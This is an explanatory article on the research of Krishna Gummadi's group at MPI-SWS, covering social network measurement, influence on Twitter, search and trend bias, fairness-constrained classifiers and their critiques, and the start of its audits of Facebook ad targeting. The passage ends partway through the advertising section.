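# Krishna Gummadi's Networked Systems group at MPI-SWS: from social network measurement to algorithmic fairness

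## Measuring social networks from outside, 2005–2010

Krishna Gummadi is a computer scientist who leads the Networked Systems group at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS), which does basic research in Saarbrücken and Kaiserslautern, Germany. The institute dates from November 2004 and is one of more than 80 that the Max Planck Society runs. Gummadi received a doctorate from the University of Washington in 2005, according to MPI-SWS's *Krishna Gummadi's Short Bio*, and joined the institute the same year. Gummadi's *Curriculum Vitae* lists tenure in 2012 and a professorship at Saarland University from 2017. Gummadi became a director of the institute on 1 June 2019, according to Saarland University's *Krishna Gummadi appointed MPI-SWS Director*.

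The group's early work was on computer networks. It built Glasnost, a public tool that let customers test whether their Internet provider was slowing down particular kinds of traffic. Gummadi puts its users at more than four million. Glasnost was already an audit, a test that compares a system's inputs and outputs from outside, without access to its code. The group soon turned to large systems in which people and algorithms shape each other's behaviour, such as Twitter, Yelp and Wikipedia. Gummadi calls these social computing systems on the group's home page, *Krishna P. Gummadi*. The researchers first studied how such networks are built and how information travels through them. Work on bias in Twitter's search results and trends later led them to ask whom automated decisions put at a disadvantage. From about 2015, much of their work dealt with protected attributes, traits such as sex or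 race that law or ethics forbids using as a basis for certain decisions. Since 2024 they have also studied TikTok feeds and the memorization of training text in language models.

Gummadi has worked repeatedly with several co-authors. Peter Druschel, the founding director of MPI-SWS, co-supervised the group's first doctoral graduate, Alan Mislove, who finished in 2009. Mislove is now at Northeastern University in Boston and, according to the university's *Alan Mislove*, served in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from January 2023 to August 2024, finally as deputy US chief technology officer for privacy. Meeyoung Cha was a postdoctoral researcher at MPI-SWS from 2008 to 2010, according to the Max Planck Society's *Security and Privacy*, and then joined the faculty of KAIST in South Korea. Since December 2023 Cha has been a scientific director at the Max Planck Institute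 for Security and Privacy in Bochum. Fabrício Benevenuto, of the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil, has written with Gummadi since the Twitter study of 2010. Niloy Ganguly and Saptarshi Ghosh have been co-authors since 2012. Ghosh was a postdoc in the group until 2016 and left to become an assistant professor at IIT Kharagpur in India.

### Four networks in 2007

In 2006, anyone who wanted to study the structure of an online social network had to ask its owner for data. A South Korean team had obtained the complete records of one site, Cyworld, but few companies would share even anonymized data, and comparing competitors would have required a non-disclosure agreement with each. For *Measurement and Analysis of Online Social Networks*, published in 2007, Mislove, Marcon and colleagues instead crawled Flickr (photographs), LiveJournal (blogs), YouTube and Orkut (Google's social network).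 A crawl automatically collects a site's public pages or records, either by following links from one user to the next or by going through user numbers in order. Scripts on 58 machines collected data on 11.3 million users and 328 million links between them.

A script took a user from a queue, fetched that user's list of friends, added any new names to the queue, and repeated this until the queue was empty. Flickr and YouTube showed whom a user linked to but not who linked to that user, so the script could not find people who linked to others in the network but had no links back. LiveJournal showed both directions, which let the team measure the loss there. With outgoing links alone, they would have missed 404,134 of 5,284,457 users, or 7.64%.

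The team used random samples of users to estimate how much of LiveJournal and Flickr it had crawled. LiveJournal offered a page that returned random users. The team drew 5,000 and found 4,773 of them, about 95.4%, already in the crawl. For Flickr, the team generated 100,000 user numbers in the site's usual format. Of these, 6,902 belonged to real accounts, and the crawl contained 26.9% of those. The 5,043 accounts it missed were mostly idle. Only 250 of them could reach the crawled network through their own links, and nearly nine in ten of the others linked to nobody. YouTube users chose their own names, which ruled out a random sample, so the crawl's coverage there is unknown.

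The Orkut data was the weakest because the crawl covered only 11.3% of the site's users. Orkut required a login and limited how fast each IP address could download, so the team stopped after more than a month, having reached 3,072,441 of about 27 million users. A crawl that stops early produces a biased sample because more paths lead to well-connected people, so the crawler reaches them first. The sample overstates the average number of friends and understates how often links run both ways.

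Mislove and colleagues tested whether another partial crawl would have looked the same by running five small ones of 80,000 users each from random starting points. Among other things, they compared the clustering coefficient, which is the share of possible links among a user's friends that actually exist, averaged over users. The five small crawls agreed fairly well, with a mean of 0.284 and a standard deviation of 0.040, but the large crawl had a coefficient of 0.171. The large crawl may miss the value for the whole of Orkut in the same way, and the paper warns against extrapolating from it.

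The structural findings are better supported by data from the other three sites. Links tended to be mutual, with 62.0% on Flickr, 73.5% on LiveJournal and 79.1% on YouTube running both ways (on Orkut all did, by design). As a result, users who received many links also tended to make many. On each site, the top 1% of users by links received (indegree) and the top 1% by links made (outdegree) overlapped by more than 65%. The overlap was less than 20% for pages on the Web, where thousands of sites link to a newspaper that links back to almost none of them. Paths between users were short, averaging between 4.25 and 5.88 steps, compared with about 16 between pages on the Web.

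All four networks had a dense core of heavily linked users surrounded by many small, tight clusters. When the team deleted the best-connected 10% of users, the largest group whose members could all reach one another broke into millions of fragments of a few people each. News or spam planted in the core would therefore spread fast. An attacker who got into the core would also be on many of the short paths between users, which is a risk for any system that infers trust from those paths.

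A single snapshot of a fast-growing site might have captured a passing stage, so the team crawled Flickr and YouTube again in May 2007, when Flickr had grown by 38% and YouTube by 83%. Flickr's statistics had barely changed, but YouTube's links had become far more symmetric because the site had started requiring both users' consent. Some measured properties of social networks therefore result from decisions by the companies that run them.

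The group released the data in anonymized form, and Gummadi estimates that more than a thousand research groups have used its network datasets. In 2017 SIGCOMM, the computer-networking section of the Association for Computing Machinery, gave the paper a Test of Time Award, citing its "novel measurement techniques" and its influence on the analysis and design of social media.

### Followers and influence on Twitter

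Twitter users did not have to follow their followers back, so they could be popular without being sociable. This raised a question that the 2007 data could not answer, which was whether a large audience meant influence. Marketers assumed that it did. Sociologists were divided between an older theory, in which a few persuasive people spread a trend to everyone else, and a newer one, associated with Duncan Watts, in which a trend's success depends on how ready society is for it and hardly at all on who starts it. In *Measuring User Influence in Twitter*, Cha, Haddadi and colleagues (2010) tested the marketers' assumption on nearly all of Twitter.

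This time Twitter's administrators helped by lifting the download limits for 58 of the group's servers, and in August 2009 the crawler went through every user number from 0 to 80 million. This avoids the bias of a link-by-link crawl because it finds isolated accounts as easily as famous ones, but it depends on the numbers being consecutive. Twitter later assigned them at random, which made such a collection impossible, as Münch, Thies and colleagues explain in *Walking Through Twitter* (2019).

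The crawl collected 54,981,152 accounts, 1,963,263,821 follow links and about 1.76 billion tweets. Cha and colleagues excluded private accounts (nearly 8%), accounts outside the main connected network, those with fewer than ten tweets, and those without a valid screen name. They ranked the remaining 6,189,636 active users in three ways. Indegree, the number of followers, measured audience size. The number of retweets, which users in 2009 marked by hand with "RT" or "via" and a name, was a proxy for the pass-along value of a user's tweets. The number of mentions, or other tweets containing the user's name, was a proxy for the ability to draw people into conversation.

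To compare two rankings they used Spearman's rank correlation coefficient,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)² / (N³ − N),

where xᵢ and yᵢ are user i's ranks on the two measures and N is the number of users. Identical rankings give +1, exactly reversed ones −1, and unrelated ones something near 0. Five invented users show how it works:

| User | Follower rank | Retweet rank | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
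| A | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 5 | −3 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squares add up to 22, and N³ − N is 125 − 5 = 120, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 22)/120 = 1 − 1.1 = −0.1. For these five, having more followers has practically no relation to getting more retweets.

On the real data Cha and colleagues obtained these values:

| Measures compared | All active users | Top 10% by followers | Top 1% by followers |
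|---|---|---|---|
| Followers and retweets | 0.549 | 0.122 | 0.109 |
| Followers and mentions | 0.638 | 0.286 | 0.309 |
| Retweets and mentions | 0.580 | 0.638 | 0.605 |

They discounted the first column because huge numbers of users had few followers and no retweets or mentions. Users with equal counts share an average rank, so these ties make the rankings look more alike. If all users tied on both measures, every difference in rank would be zero and the formula would return a perfect 1, even though neither measure ranked any user above another. Among relatively popular users, where ties matter less, retweets and mentions were still correlated, but follower counts were only weakly correlated with either.

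The top accounts also differed by measure. News outlets, politicians and entertainers had the most followers; news sites and content aggregators such as Mashable had the most retweets; celebrities had the most mentions. Only Ashton Kutcher and Puff Daddy made the top 20 on all three lists. The paper's subtitle, "The Million Follower Fallacy", comes from Avnit, who coined the phrase in a 2009 Internet draft. He cited anecdotal evidence that some people follow back out of politeness and that many do not read every tweet they receive. In *nobody has a million twitter followers*, Dash (2010) identified another source of inflated follower counts, the list of suggested accounts that Twitter showed to newcomers. Creative Commons did not get more responses after Twitter put it on that list.

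Cha and colleagues tested whether influence carries over from one subject to another. They took three big stories of 2009, the Iranian election, swine flu and the death of Michael Jackson, and found 13,219 users who had tweeted about all three, fewer than 2% of those who had tweeted about any of them. Among the better-followed of these users, ranks by retweets correlated at 0.48 to 0.62 between topics and ranks by mentions at 0.59 to 0.80, so users who ranked high on one topic tended to rank high on the others. The researchers conclude that influential users can spread information outside their field, but caution that the sample includes only people who chose to discuss all three stories.

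To measure change over time, the team followed the top 100 users on each list, 233 different people and organisations in all, from January to August 2009. For every 15-day window they computed the probability that a random tweet was a retweet or a mention of a given user, which corrected for Twitter's growth. The probability of being retweeted rose slightly for everyone. The probability of being mentioned fell for the ten most-followed accounts, mostly news media, and held steady for the next 90, mostly celebrities. It rose for the rest, who made a visible effort to answer their audience. Among 60 accounts that each covered only one of the three stories, those that kept all their tweets to a single topic gained the most.

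The paper infers from this that influence comes "through concerted effort" and not by accident. The data cannot establish that, because every account in the comparison had ended up popular, and people who replied just as diligently but stayed obscure were left out. The paper describes this part of the analysis as "in retrospect but not causal".

### How far the follower result holds

The drop in correlation from 0.549 to 0.122 is the study's best-known result, but part of it may come from how the sample was selected. Among people who all have many followers, differences in follower count are small relative to everything else that affects retweets, so the correlation is lower even if the underlying relation is the same throughout. Height is likewise less correlated with success in basketball among professionals than among all players.

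For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose that followers and retweets, suitably rescaled, followed a joint bell curve with a rank correlation of 0.549. Keeping only the top tenth of users by followers would lower the correlation to about 0.25, and keeping only the top hundredth would lower it to a little under 0.2. The observed values, 0.122 and 0.109, are lower, so under this assumption selection explains much of the drop but not all of it. For mentions, selection explains almost all of the drop, since the same calculation predicts about 0.3 and a little over 0.2, and the study found 0.286 and 0.309. Ties had also inflated the starting correlations, so selection could account for even more of the drop.

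Cha and colleagues report similar results when the top users are chosen by retweets or by mentions, which shows that selecting by followers did not cause the result. But selecting by retweets narrows the range of retweets in the same way, so this check does not rule out the narrowed range as the cause. The top-100 lists are better evidence. The three lists contain 233 different accounts, and narrowing a range cannot produce that much difference in who ranks at the top.

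The timing of the data is a lesser concern. The crawler collected follower counts only as they stood in 2009, while the retweets and mentions went back to 2006, and such a mismatch can weaken a correlation. The authors reply that nearly three quarters of users had joined in 2009. Their decision to count total retweets matters more, because an account that tweets constantly has more chances to collect them. They acknowledge this choice, and when they divided retweets by the number of tweets, local opinion leaders ranked highest instead.

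A retweet shows that someone passed a message on, but that person might have done so anyway after seeing the same news elsewhere. Retweet counts also leave out everyone who reads a tweet and does nothing. Münch and colleagues think that later researchers over-read the 2010 paper when they took mentions for a better measure of influence than followers. People have to see a tweet before they can react to it, so they argue that the two measures should be considered together. That seems right. The study supports a narrower claim than the *Harvard Business Review* headline that MPI-SWS lists, "On Twitter, Followers Don't Equal Influence". Across all users, follower and retweet counts do rise together to some degree. Among accounts that are already popular, the follower count is a poor guide to which ones people will retweet, and this is the comparison that matters to an advertiser choosing between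 celebrities.

A separate crawl from the same summer also found that follower counts were a weak guide to retweets. For *What is Twitter, a Social Network or a News Media?* (2010), Kwak, Lee and colleagues started from the blogger Perez Hilton, followed links outwards and collected 41.7 million profiles. They ranked users by followers, by retweets and by PageRank, Google's method of weighting a link by the importance of whoever makes it. On a scale of agreement from 0 to 1, the follower and PageRank lists scored above 0.6, and the retweet list scored below 0.4 against either. Only four users made all three top 20s. The retweets came only from tweets on trending topics, which favours news, but the two teams used different crawls and statistics, so the gap is unlikely to be an accident of one team's method. (The teams disagree on how often Twitter users followed each other back. Kwak and colleagues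 found it in 22.1% of linked pairs, while Cha and colleagues give a reciprocity of 10%. Both figures are far below Flickr's.) A third study from 2010, *Influence and Passivity in Social Media*, found that having many followers did not necessarily mean a user could get people to click on links.

More recent work fits the narrower reading. *Analyzing Social Media Engagement of Computer Science Conferences* (Ortiz, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) studied 22 conference accounts on X, formerly Twitter. ICML, a machine-learning conference, had the most followers (74,115) but ranked 16th in how often its posts drew a repost or a reply. *Dominance or Fair Play in Social Networks?* (2025) found that Facebook influencers who stop posting for more than six months keep most of their followers, so follower counts partly reflect past popularity.

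Follower counts also matter less to a post's reach than they did in 2009, when a tweet went to everyone who followed its author. TikTok distributes most views through a recommendation feed, and *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) describes a post's reach there as only loosely tied to its author's follower count. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (Wang and Singhal, 2026) compared posts with identical text by different authors in 250 of the recommendation feeds that outsiders run on Bluesky, a Twitter-like service. Authors whose posts a feed had shown before got more exposure for the same text, and authors new to the feed lost 74% of the comparisons even when they had more followers than their rival.

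## From biased rankings to fair classifiers, 2011–2018

The 2010 Twitter study compared users by the attention they received. By 2015, people also found tweets through the site's search page and list of trending topics, where an algorithm set the order. The group began to ask whether that order favoured some people over others.

### Whose tweets come first

Search results can lean towards one party because the algorithm favours it, or because most people tweeting about the subject support it. To separate these causes, Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Search Bias*, scored each tweet from −1 (Republican) to +1 (Democratic) and computed three measures for each query. Input bias is the average score of all tweets that match the query. Output bias is the score of the ranked list, with more weight on the top results. Ranking bias is output bias minus input bias.

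The weighting comes from averaging the scores of the top result alone, then the top two, then the top three and so on, and taking the mean of those averages. Suppose three tweets score +1, 0 and −1, giving an input bias of 0. If Twitter lists them in that order, the successive averages are 1, 0.5 and 0, so the output bias is 0.5, all of it due to the ranking.

Each tweet's score reflects the politics of its author rather than its text. The researchers inferred each author's interests from the accounts that person followed, then compared them with the interests of 865 users whom others had listed as Democrats and 1,348 listed as Republicans. This method gave the right party for about 92% of the US senators it could score and 86% of ordinary users who stated their politics in their profiles.

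The audit covered 14–21 December 2015, when each party held a presidential primary debate. The 25 queries were the names of 17 candidates and eight phrases or hashtags for the debates. Every ten minutes the team saved the top 20 results without logging in, to avoid personalisation. For the input, they collected 8.2 million matching tweets from Twitter's public stream.

| Queries about | Input bias | Ranking bias | Output bias |
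|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic candidates | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Republican candidates | 0.07 | −0.18 | −0.11 |
| The Democratic debate | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| The Republican debate | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.32 |

On average the ranking moved a candidate's results towards that candidate's own party, but it raised the Democratic lean of Donald Trump's results from 0.19 to 0.29. It raised the lean of Hillary Clinton's results from 0.03 to 0.21. Such shifts can arise without a partisan algorithm. When Kulshrestha and colleagues sorted the same tweets by retweets alone, they got similar ranking biases for most queries (−0.46 for Jeb Bush, against −0.40 under Twitter's own ranking). The most popular tweets about Bush came mostly from Republicans, although the people tweeting about him leaned slightly Democratic overall.

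A random sample of 1,000 Twitter users leaned Democratic, scoring 0.25 rather than zero, so the people tweeting about Trump, at 0.19, were slightly less Democratic than Twitter users in general. An author's leaning matched the slant that human judges saw in about three quarters or more of strongly partisan tweets, but had little relation to the slant of mild ones.

In the companion study, *Who Makes Trends?*, Chakraborty, Messias and colleagues (2017) asked which of Twitter's US users make a topic trend. Mislove had estimated the gender and race of the site's US users in 2011. From July to September 2016, Chakraborty's team collected a 1% random sample of all tweets and checked the US list of trends every five minutes. They defined a trend's promoters as the people who had used the hashtag before it reached the list. Face++, a commercial face-recognition service, estimated gender, race and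 age from the profile photographs of about 1.7 million US users. This produced 1,430 trends with at least 100 promoters with estimated demographics.

For 61% of trends, the promoters' gender mix differed significantly from that of Twitter's US users. The figure was 80% for race, 77% for age and 88% for all three combined. Face++ made many mistakes. On 100 photographs, it agreed with the majority of three volunteers on gender 88% of the time, on race 79% and on age group 68%. But the team used it for both the promoters and the comparison population, so its errors are more likely to have obscured real differences than to have created false ones.

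Chakraborty and colleagues called a group under-represented if its share of promoters was less than 80% of its share of users. Black women were the most under-represented of the groups by race and gender. Small groups can fall below that line by chance. If 100 promoters were drawn at random from Twitter's users, Black women, at 7.1% of users, would fall below it about 27% of the time. But Black men, at 6.6%, would do so at least as often, so chance does not explain why Black women came out lowest. The people who took up a topic once it was trending resembled Twitter's population more closely than the promoters did.

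The group put both methods online so that anyone could look up a user's inferred leaning or a trend's promoters. In *Equality of Voice* (2018), the group suggested that a main cause of such bias was unfair representation among the users whose activity the algorithm counts.

### A limit on what a classifier may learn

These studies measured bias in systems that other people had built. Meanwhile, Muhammad Bilal Zafar, a co-author of the search study, was working with Isabel Valera, Manuel Gomez Rodriguez and Gummadi on how to build less biased systems. They presented their method at a workshop in 2015 and published it in 2017. Gummadi's later European Research Council grant built on this work.

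A classifier sorts cases into two classes, such as loan applicants to accept and to reject. Its makers train it on past cases, each with features (income or years of schooling, for example) and a label that records the outcome. Logistic regression, the main technique in these papers, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The classifier accepts everyone whose total is zero or more. People with a total of exactly zero lie on the decision boundary, which is a straight line if there are two features. The papers treat the total as the person's signed distance from this boundary, so a total far above or below zero means a clear acceptance or rejection. Training searches for the weights with the lowest loss, a number that rises as predictions on the past cases get worse.

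US law distinguishes disparate treatment, in which a decision depends on a protected attribute, from disparate impact, in which a rule that looks neutral hurts one group more. Deleting the protected attribute from the features prevents the simplest form of disparate treatment, but other features may correlate with it and still produce a disparate impact. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's rule of thumb for disparate impact is the 80% rule that Chakraborty and colleagues borrowed, under which one group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the other's.

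That rule is hard to build into training. Acceptance rates stay flat as the boundary moves and then jump when somebody crosses it, which gives an optimisation program little to follow. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, replaced it with a smoother quantity, the covariance between the protected attribute and the signed distance:

minimise L(θ) subject to −c ≤ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) d(xᵢ) ≤ c

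Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and N for the number of people. The value zᵢ is 1 or 0 depending on person i's group, z̄ is the average of those values, and d(xᵢ) is the person's signed distance. The threshold c sets how strict the fairness constraint is. For a linear classifier the covariance changes in proportion to the weights, so the problem remains convex and standard methods can find the best solution. The method needs each person's group only during training.

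Four invented people show the calculation. Half are in group 1, so z̄ is 0.5.

| Person | Group z | Distance d | z − z̄ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

The products add up to 2, and dividing by four gives a covariance of 0.5. The classifier accepts both members of group 1 and one of the two in group 0 (D, who is on the boundary). With c set to 0.1, training would have to find different weights.

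For two groups, the covariance is zero exactly when their average distances are equal. Here the averages are 1.5 and −0.5. Equal averages do not guarantee equal acceptance rates. If both members of group 1 stood at 1, and those of group 0 at 3 and −1, both averages would be 1 and the covariance zero, yet the classifier would accept all of group 1 and half of group 0. Equal acceptance rates do not guarantee a covariance close to zero either, although Zafar and colleagues state that they do in a large enough training set. Distances of 3 and −1 in one group and 1 and −1 in the other give equal rates but unequal averages, however many people share those positions. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that they have "only empirically observed" the link between a lower covariance and a better ratio of acceptance rates.

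They did observe it on two real datasets. The Adult dataset has 45,222 people, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year; 31% of the men and 11% of the women do. The Bank dataset has 41,188 customers, and the task is to predict who takes out a term deposit, with age as the protected attribute. As c fell, acceptance rates converged and accuracy declined. The paper shows the loss of accuracy only in graphs, and its text describes the loss as "modest" in the tests with race and often small overall.

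A small loss of accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems on such data. A program that predicted a low income for everybody would be right about 75% of the time on Adult, and one that predicted no deposit for everybody would be right 89% of the time on Bank. Both would accept nobody, so their acceptance rates would be equal across groups. How a classifier reaches equality therefore matters. On Adult, the constrained classifiers accepted more women and fewer men, but on Bank they only turned down younger and older customers they would otherwise have accepted, which is of little use to a bank looking for subscribers.

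Partly for this reason, Zafar and colleagues also posed the reverse problem, which minimises the covariance while keeping the loss within a chosen margin of its minimum. This fits the "business necessity" defence in US law, under which an employer may justify some disparate impact but must keep it as small as the business's needs allow. A stricter version prevents chosen individuals who would otherwise be accepted from being rejected, but it made classifiers less accurate for the same ratio of acceptance rates.

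### Disparate mistreatment and the COMPAS data

Equal acceptance rates are a reasonable aim when past decisions were biased and nobody knows which of them were right. If reliable outcomes exist, the same aim may force a classifier to turn down qualified people. For such cases, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, proposed that a classifier's error rates should be equal across groups, and called a difference in those rates disparate mistreatment. Which errors matter depends on the decision. In bail cases, the relevant measure may be the false positive rate, the share of people who would not reoffend but whom the classifier marks as likely to. In lending, it may be the share of creditworthy applicants the classifier turns away.

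The new constraint keeps the covariance but replaces the distance d with

g = min(0, y·d),

where y is the true label, +1 or −1. If the prediction is right, y and d have the same sign and g is zero. If it is wrong, g is negative and grows with the distance on the wrong side. Someone who did not reoffend (y = −1) but stands at d = 2 contributes −2, while the same person at d = −2 contributes nothing. Only misclassified people therefore affect the constraint, and a further restriction to people with one true label isolates false positives or false negatives. The cost is that the problem is no longer convex. The team solved it with a heuristic that works well in practice but may miss the best solution.

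Zafar and colleagues tested the method on data about COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica, a news organisation, had compiled records of people assessed with the tool in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, including whether they reoffended within two years. The researchers used 5,278 of these people, all Black or white, and trained their own classifier, separate from COMPAS, on age, gender, race, number of prior offences and severity of the charge. Without a constraint, this classifier wrongly marked 35% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend as future reoffenders, against 17% of the white ones. It missed 31% of the Black defendants who did reoffend and 61% of the white ones.

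The table shows what happened when they tried to equalise both error rates. Each gap is the rate for Black defendants minus the rate for white defendants.

| Method | Accuracy | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.668 | 0.18 | −0.30 |
| Covariance constraint | 0.661 | 0.03 | −0.11 |
| Heavier penalties for chosen errors | 0.660 | 0.01 | −0.09 |
| Separate thresholds afterwards | 0.645 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

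The constraint removed most of the disparity while reducing accuracy by less than one percentage point. The simple baseline in the third row also did this by retraining the classifier with growing penalties on the errors that hurt the worse-off group, so the COMPAS result does not show that the covariance method was needed. However, the baseline did much worse on some of the artificial datasets. Separate thresholds, a technique that Moritz Hardt and colleagues published in 2016, left the smallest disparity but reduced accuracy the most. Zafar and colleagues attribute the disparity that remained with their method to the small training set of 2,639 people.

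The main advantage claimed for the method was that the finished classifier can work without the protected attribute. The COMPAS experiment did not test this, because race was one of the features. On artificial data, the method without the attribute was about five percentage points less accurate than methods that used it.

The COMPAS data are also weak. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) does not use them because other researchers had found measurement biases and leakage of the outcome into the data. That is a serious problem for a standard that depends on knowing which predictions were wrong.

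### Objections to equal rates

Kleinberg and colleagues and, separately, Chouldechova proved that some kinds of fairness are incompatible. Suppose a classifier has the same false positive and false negative rates in two groups, but a larger share of one group reoffends. Then, except in special cases such as perfect prediction, a "high risk" label cannot be equally reliable in both.

The reoffending rates in the COMPAS data, 52% for Black and 39% for white defendants, show why. A classifier might miss 40% of reoffenders and wrongly flag 20% of the others in both groups. Among 100 Black defendants, it would flag 31.2 of the 52 who reoffend and 9.6 of the 48 who do not, so 76% of its flags would be right. Among 100 white defendants, it would flag 23.4 of 39 and 12.2 of 61, so only 66% would be right. No training method can avoid this. Zafar and colleagues accept the result but reply that the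 best imperfect compromise is still worth finding, which is why their constraints allow a tolerance. That is a fair answer for an engineer, but somebody still has to choose which rates to equalise.

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, criticized using the protected attribute to train a classifier but withholding it when the classifier makes decisions. Such a classifier can reduce a disparity only through features that correlate with the attribute. In their artificial example, an employer has always hired on work experience alone, and women have less of it on average. A classifier trained this way to equalize hiring rates comes close by also weighing hair length. It rejects some short-haired women whom it would have hired on experience and accepts some long-haired men. If the other features reveal a person's sex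 completely, a flexible enough classifier can reconstruct it and treat men and women differently without receiving it as an input.

They also proved that, for given acceptance rates in each group, the most accurate rule ranks people by their probability of success and applies a separate threshold to each group. A classifier that ignores the attribute can at best equal that rule's accuracy. The proof assumes that the decision-maker knows the true probabilities and may use the attribute when deciding. Gummadi's group designed its method to make decisions without the attribute, since the law may forbid its use or the information may be missing. The stricter version of *Fairness Constraints* could also protect the short-haired women in the training data from losing their jobs, though hair length would still be irrelevant to the work.

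Gummadi's group had itself relaxed the requirement that classifiers ignore the sensitive attribute a few months earlier. *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2017), written with Adrian Weller of the University of Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute, allowed a separate classifier for each group of people. Under "preferred treatment", no group would get more acceptances from another group's classifier than from its own. Under "preferred impact", every group gets at least as many acceptances as it would if acceptance rates had to be equal. On artificial data, accuracy was 0.87 without constraints, 0.57 when rates had to be equal and the classifier could not use the attribute, and 0.76 with preferred impact. Both conditions apply to groups as a whole, so an individual member may still do worse.

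Sam Corbett-Davies, Sharad Goel and colleagues objected to requiring parity at all. They proved in 2017 that the most accurate rule with equal acceptance rates, or with equal false positive rates, generally needs a different threshold for each group, so two people with the same risk may receive different decisions. But a single threshold can produce unequal error rates even when the risk estimates are perfect. Suppose everyone has either a 60% or a 20% risk of reoffending, and a judge detains everyone at 60%, regardless of group. If half of one group is at 60%, then 60 of every 100 people in that group would not have reoffended, and the judge detains 20 of those 60, or 33%. If a fifth of the other group is at 60%, the judge detains 8 of the 72 who would not have reoffended, or 11%.

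The argument for a single risk threshold is a stronger objection to disparate mistreatment than to the group's earlier standard. *Fairness Constraints* was meant for data with biased labels, where the estimated risks are also suspect and a single threshold would reproduce the bias. Disparate mistreatment assumes that the recorded outcomes are trustworthy, which is when the case for a single threshold is strongest.

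All of these standards concern how decisions turn out for groups. Nina Grgić-Hlača, a researcher at MPI-SWS and Saarland University, worked with Elissa Redmiles of the University of Maryland, Weller and Gummadi to study which information people think it is fair to use at all. For *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), they surveyed 576 people about ten kinds of information that COMPAS uses, in the setting of bail decisions. A majority judged half of them unfair to use. Their reasons mostly had little to do with discrimination. In a pilot survey, the most common consideration was whether the information was relevant. Respondents often disagreed, but mainly about facts, such as whether a feature causes crime, and less about the moral implications of those facts.

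### Constraints in training or thresholds afterwards

An engineer who wants equal error rates can constrain the training, as Gummadi's group did, or train the most accurate model available and then set a threshold for each demographic group. Cruz and Hardt (the latter a co-inventor of the threshold method) compared these approaches using about 11,000 models on six datasets, mostly from US census surveys. In every case, setting thresholds on the most accurate model matched or beat all the alternatives they tested, at every level of disparity. Many researchers had assumed that this simpler method must be inferior.

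Cruz and Hardt identify two errors in earlier comparisons. Researchers had compared methods built on underlying models of different quality, and had compared a method that equalised error rates completely with others that did so only in part. Ranking the methods in the COMPAS table above by accuracy would repeat the second error. Separate thresholds had the lowest accuracy but left almost no gap, while the covariance constraint left a false negative gap of 11 points, so the figures don't show which method is more accurate at the same gap. To make such comparisons possible, Cruz and Hardt wrote a version of the threshold method that stops at any chosen level of disparity.

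The study did not test the method from Gummadi's group, and it covered only tabular data, where current techniques already estimate risk well. On three of the five main datasets, the most accurate starting model came from a training-time method designed for fairness, possibly because such methods use more computing power. Still, the result shifts the burden of proof to advocates of training-time methods. Where the decision-maker knows each person's sensitive attribute and may lawfully use it, thresholds require less computation and work at least as well as the training-time methods in the comparison. The case for the constraints developed by Gummadi's group is strongest where the attribute is unavailable or may not be used when the decision is made, but the objection about proxies also applies there.

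## The ERC grant and the audits of advertising and marketplaces, 2017–2023

In 2017 Gummadi proposed extending the work on fair classifiers to social computing systems as a whole. The European Research Council (ERC), the EU's funder of basic research, chose his project, "Foundations for Fair Social Computing", in that year's call for Advanced Grants, which go to established researchers. The award was €2.49 million over five years, and the ERC funded 12% of the 2,167 proposals in the round, according to Saarland Informatics Campus' *Krishna Gummadi awarded ERC Advanced Grant*. The body of that announcement has "Consolidator Grant", a type for researchers at an earlier stage, but the grant is listed as an Advanced Grant in the headline and in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. The last reporting period ended on 30 June 2023, so a five-year project would have begun in July 2018.

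The plan grouped ten fairness principles under three headings taken from research on justice in organisations. Distributive fairness concerns the outcomes of a computation, such as who gets a loan. Procedural fairness concerns how the system arrives at those outcomes, and informational fairness concerns what people can find out about both. The first principle was non-discrimination, and Gummadi described the fairness constraints as an early success in applying it. The public summary does not list the other nine.

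By then Gummadi was already auditing Facebook's advertising system with Mislove and two researchers in France. Oana Goga, a former postdoc in the group, had moved to the research agency CNRS, and Patrick Loiseau worked at Université Grenoble Alpes and also listed MPI-SWS as an affiliation. Giridhari Venkatadri, a doctoral student at Northeastern University, co-authored all three papers on Facebook that came out in the first half of 2018. Their acknowledgements list the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation and the US National Science Foundation, among other funders, but not the ERC.

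### Discriminatory targeting without protected attributes

In 2016 ProPublica reported that Facebook let advertisers exclude people by "ethnic affinity", a label for users interested in content about a particular ethnic community. Facebook responded by banning the label in advertisements for housing, jobs and financial services. Speicher, Ali and colleagues (2018), in *Potential for Discrimination in Online Targeted Advertising*, argued that such bans were far from sufficient. They proposed judging an advertisement by the people the advertiser selects, regardless of the method.

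Their measure starts from the relevant audience, meaning everyone who might find the advertisement useful:

representation ratio = (share of the group's relevant members selected) / (share of all other relevant people selected)

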